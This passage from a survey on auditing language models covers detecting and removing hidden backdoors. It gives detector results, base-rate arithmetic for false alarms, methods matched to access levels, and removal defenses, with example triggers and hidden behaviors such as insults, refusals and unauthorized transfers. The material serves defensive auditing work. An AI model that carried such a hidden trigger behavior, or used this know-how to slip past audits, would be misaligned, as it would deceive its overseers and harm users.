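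The researchers then planted their own backdoors, using two datasets and three forms of trigger: a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an uncommon sentence structure. Word triggers were relatively easy to detect. But changing how intensely the model trained on the poisoned examples made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. One detector found almost no backdoors on one of the datasets even with the usual training. A detector with a good average score on a benchmark can therefore still fail almost completely on particular data.

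The advantage of word triggers fits the idea that unusual triggers are easier to detect, but a rare word is also much shorter than a sentence, which might also explain the advantage. All the models were versions of one small classifier, so the exact numbers may not apply to large language models.

TrojAI's evaluators found a similar problem with weak backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that in one round on large language models, four detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. Clean examples that contain a natural trigger tend to lower its success rate, so scores for near-perfect backdoors may be too optimistic for natural triggers.

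How well probes work also depends on the backdoor's design. The same evaluators trained linear probes on inputs with and without known trigger strings. The best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUROC of 0.998 when the backdoor's training examples put the hidden output directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Many test models are also unrealistic because all of their fine-tuning data concern one subject or behavior. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with the originals:

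1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. See which words the average difference makes more likely. Also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated prompts.

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences still revealed its subject. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

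An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method doesn't require the trigger, so it is useful for behaviors that tests don't set off. However, it reveals only what the training was about, so the auditor still has to work out when the behavior appears.

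The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its training loss by representing cake in every context. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never rose above the level for naming the broad subject.

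Mixing had less consistent effects in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 61 models, each with about one billion parameters, to show one of three harmless behaviors. Two of the behaviors have natural concept triggers. In one, the model favors Italian dishes when the subject is food, and in the other, it brings up submarines when the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often.

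They then tried to identify the behaviors with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The strength of the behavior may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. One of Minder and colleagues' models also learned its false facts less well when unrelated data diluted them.

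How a model learned its behavior had a larger effect. The oracles identified the behavior 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time when the researchers worked it into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how an unplanned behavior would arise. The rate was 16% for models that had learned the behavior from another model's answers.

An auditor should look for traces early if the model has had narrow fine-tuning, since the check is simple and doesn't require guessing a trigger. If the model has only had broad training, finding no traces is very weak evidence that it has no hidden behavior.

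### Nine real backdoors among 59 alarms

Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored. Its detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, so it will flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor.

In general, let π be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the detector flags, and a the share of clean models that it flags. Then:

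> share of flagged models with a backdoor = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

| Situation, for 1,000 models | Flagged | Backdoored among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Detector catches every backdoor | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| False alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% | 14 | 9 | 65% |
| 100 backdoored models instead of 10 | 135 | 90 | 67% |

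Reducing false alarms improves the result much more than catching the last backdoor does. The detector is also better at ruling out backdoors than at confirming them. If it doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

A second detector with the same error rates would leave about eight backdoored models and two or three clean ones, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. An unplanted trigger could fool both. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, as we would expect if each team's detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

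Few studies test enough clean models to distinguish a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 0.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

Which clean models an auditor uses matters as much as how many. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights' response to each token, then compares this with the same measurement in a few clean fine-tuned copies of the same original model. The comparison is needed because ranking tokens by the size of the change alone gives similar results even for two unrelated clean copies. After the comparison, the top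 token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger".

But when the clean models were trained with a different recipe, the method wrongly flagged two of the six. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size reduced this to zero. An auditor rarely knows a supplier's recipe, so such false alarms would be easy to cause and hard to recognize.

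Some scanners can label a model suspicious without labeling it backdoored. In an initial test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labeled all five clean models suspicious and none backdoored, in four cases because of an anomaly involving rare or special tokens. If a person has to examine every suspicious model, a scanner with these results saves no work on the clean ones.

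Detectors that monitor a model in use also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to predict the larger model's output and treats poor predictions as a warning sign. At most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal by this measure. But some clean answers are also hard to predict, especially short ones, and the normal range depends on what users ask for. A threshold that works for one group of users may therefore fail for another.

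### Why natural triggers make this worse

Every language model has many harmless behaviors that depend on context. It answers French questions in French, adds warnings to advice about medication and writes more formally in a cover letter than in a text message. Suppose a model has 1,000 such behaviors and one hidden behavior that matters. A detector with the same error rates as before would flag about 50 of the harmless behaviors and probably the hidden one. Each flagged behavior would have less than a 2% chance of being the hidden one, even though the model certainly has one.

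When a trigger is unusual, the auditor can shorten the list of candidates by looking at the inputs, because there is little legitimate reason for a meaningless string to change a model's behavior. But clean models also react oddly to some rare tokens, and Zhao and colleagues' search of backdoored models turned up words that nobody had planted as triggers.

A natural trigger looks like any other context, so only the conduct distinguishes the hidden behavior from the harmless ones. The auditor therefore has to list the conduct that would be bad, such as issuing unauthorized commands, writing insecure code or favoring one company's products. If only one in 100 harmless behaviors resembles something on the list, the 50 false leads per model fall to about one for every two models.

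The auditor should first write the list of suspected behaviors. This takes little effort, and many methods for natural triggers need one to start from. The list can't include behaviors nobody has thought of, so the auditor should also spend some time reading the model's strangest answers without looking for anything in particular.

### Matching the method to the access

The table lists a promising method for each kind of trigger and access, along with its main weakness. The choices are judgments, because few studies have tested the same method on several kinds of trigger. We assume that an auditor with a reference model also has the weights.

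| Trigger | Training data | Weights | Reference model | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual string, such as "cf" | Count strings that are rare elsewhere, but many harmless ones qualify | Microsoft's scanner, but it may miss backdoors with varied outputs | Read the trigger from weight changes, but tests cover only small models | Reconstruct the output with BAIT, but the output must be nearly fixed |
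| Natural fixed string, such as "Current year: 2024" | Train the model to name its trigger, but other phrases may work too | Microsoft's scanner, but common phrases can crowd out the trigger | Subtract the original's activations, but the right feature is hard to find | Replay real conversations, but subtle conduct goes unnoticed |
| Diffuse, such as Bible style | Group examples by style and compare the answers, but harmless groups differ too | Functional attribution during use, but it is slow and can't warn before the trigger arrives | Activation matching, but the prompts must include a similar style | Send the same requests in many styles, but the auditor must think of the right one |
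| Concept, such as a politician | Train the model to report its behavior, but many reports are false | Trace the bad response back to features, but this failed in realistic tests | Activation matching, but it also gives false leads | Compare several models' answers, but honest disagreements stand out too |
| Situation absent from tests, such as real users | Look for examples that tie bad conduct to signs of real use, but unplanned behavior may have none | Fine-tune a few parameters on the suspected behavior, but the auditor must guess it | Look for traces of narrow fine-tuning, but broad training leaves few | Replay conversations with realistic tools, but the model may notice the test |

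If the auditor can ask the supplier for one more thing, a reference model is probably the best choice. It adds a method for every kind of trigger, and activation matching and the search for traces don't require the auditor to know the bad behavior. The supplier only has to provide a copy from before the fine-tuning. A public base model may also be enough. When Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, their agent did about as well as it did with copies from just before the fine-tuning. But Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference, because the behavior could have arisen at any stage of a long training process.

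Scanning for fixed strings mostly takes computing time, so an auditor can start a scanner and work on something else meanwhile. Reese and colleagues consider reconstructing the trigger the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster but worked best on small models with reference sets. It may also suit natural triggers less well, since *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that its method reads triggers made of common tokens least well. An attacker who knows such a method can also design a backdoor to evade it.

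For triggers that are concepts or situations, the auditor's own time matters more, because someone has to choose the topics, make the tests realistic and read the worst answers. If the main concern is a natural trigger, most of the human effort should go into these tasks. Situations that tests leave out deserve attention even though the methods are weakest there.

### Removal without knowing the trigger

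An owner who cannot find the trigger can still try to remove the hidden behavior. This avoids part of the base-rate problem, because the company in the example could treat all 59 flagged models without working out which nine have a backdoor. However, the 50 clean models would lose some performance without any benefit.

In January 2026, Kim and Lee, in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, proposed a defense for developers who fine-tune a model on data they don't fully trust:

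1. Choose four meaningless triggers, such as "mn". Put each into 1% of the training examples and replace the answers there with a fixed sequence of random words.
2. Fine-tune the model on all the data. It learns the four known backdoors along with any that an attacker planted.
3. Take 128 examples that are known to be clean and add the known triggers to them. Train the model to give the normal answers instead of the random words.

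The last step minimizes this penalty:

> −log p(y | x) − λ log σ( p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d) )

Here x is a clean prompt, y is its normal answer, x_d is the same prompt with a known trigger, and y_d is the sequence of random words. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises toward 1 as z grows, so the penalty falls when the normal answer becomes more likely than the random words. λ, here 0.1, sets how much the penalty counts compared with answering clean prompts well.

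The idea is that the model represents the known and unknown backdoors in similar ways, so removing one kind weakens the other. There is some evidence for this, as the known triggers sometimes set off the attacker's behavior before the last step.

The table shows attack success rates for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, before and after the defense. The hidden behavior was either insulting the user or refusing to answer.

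| Trigger | Insults: before | Insults: after | Refusals: before | Refusals: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 0.9% | 87.6% | 1.8% |
| Natural phrase "As my personal assistant," | 83.5% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 1.4% |
| Inserted sentence about a 3D movie | 96.3% | 0.5% | 86.7% | 3.7% |
| Rare sentence structure | 96.3% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 1.8% |
| Prompt rewritten in GPT-4o's style | 83.5% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 2.3% |

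The defense removed the natural phrase as easily as the rare token, and it also worked on diffuse triggers. By comparison, simply fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples left the "cf" backdoor for insults working 80% of the time. But the natural phrase was probably almost as rare in clean examples as "cf" was, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defense would work on a trigger that clean examples often contain.

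The defense can reduce accuracy, and how well it works depends on its settings. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 90% of the test prompts correctly after training on clean data, but only 77% to 89% after poisoned training and the defense. On a smaller Qwen model that insulted users, the defense worked well with four known triggers but failed with six, leaving 39% to 97% of attacks successful. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many triggers, the model learns to respond specially to anything odd. They also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than many attacks need.

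A company that downloads a finished model can't add triggers to the original training data. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a similar procedure for this case on an agent with eight billion parameters. They planted one backdoor to stand in for an attacker's unknown one, then installed a known backdoor and trained the known one away. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone.

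In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 15 experiments the original remained fully active, in 10 it partly survived, and in 19 its trigger now set off the new backdoor's behavior. (These counts fall short of 44% of 115, probably because the percentages leave out experiments in which the second backdoor failed to install.)

Training away the known backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. Training the agent simply to carry on with the user's task left the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the known trigger and refuse the bad action achieved this in 14 of 18 runs.

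Installing a second backdoor with the same type of trigger, such as another location, always at least partly disrupted the original. This suggests that a defender, who can't know which type of trigger the attacker chose, could install one known backdoor of each type. However, the effect may come from the experiment's design. In the training data, the agent responded to every location trigger by first writing "Magic location detected!" This shared phrase probably linked the two backdoors, but a real attacker's examples would be unlikely to contain the defender's phrase.

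Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When the agent had two to four, installing another erased only about 36% of them. Overall, training away one of the originals also disabled 52 of the 60 others, but this requires knowing its trigger. Starting with the network-address trigger was the least useful.

After any of these procedures, the owner of a real model cannot measure the attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. The owner can repeat the tests that don't depend on the trigger, but tests of the model's internals may be misleading, because a detector that reads activations could still flag a backdoor that no longer does anything. In an agent that Huang and colleagues examined after removal, the original network address no longer caused an unauthorized transfer,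 but the intermediate layers still showed traces of the agent recognizing it.
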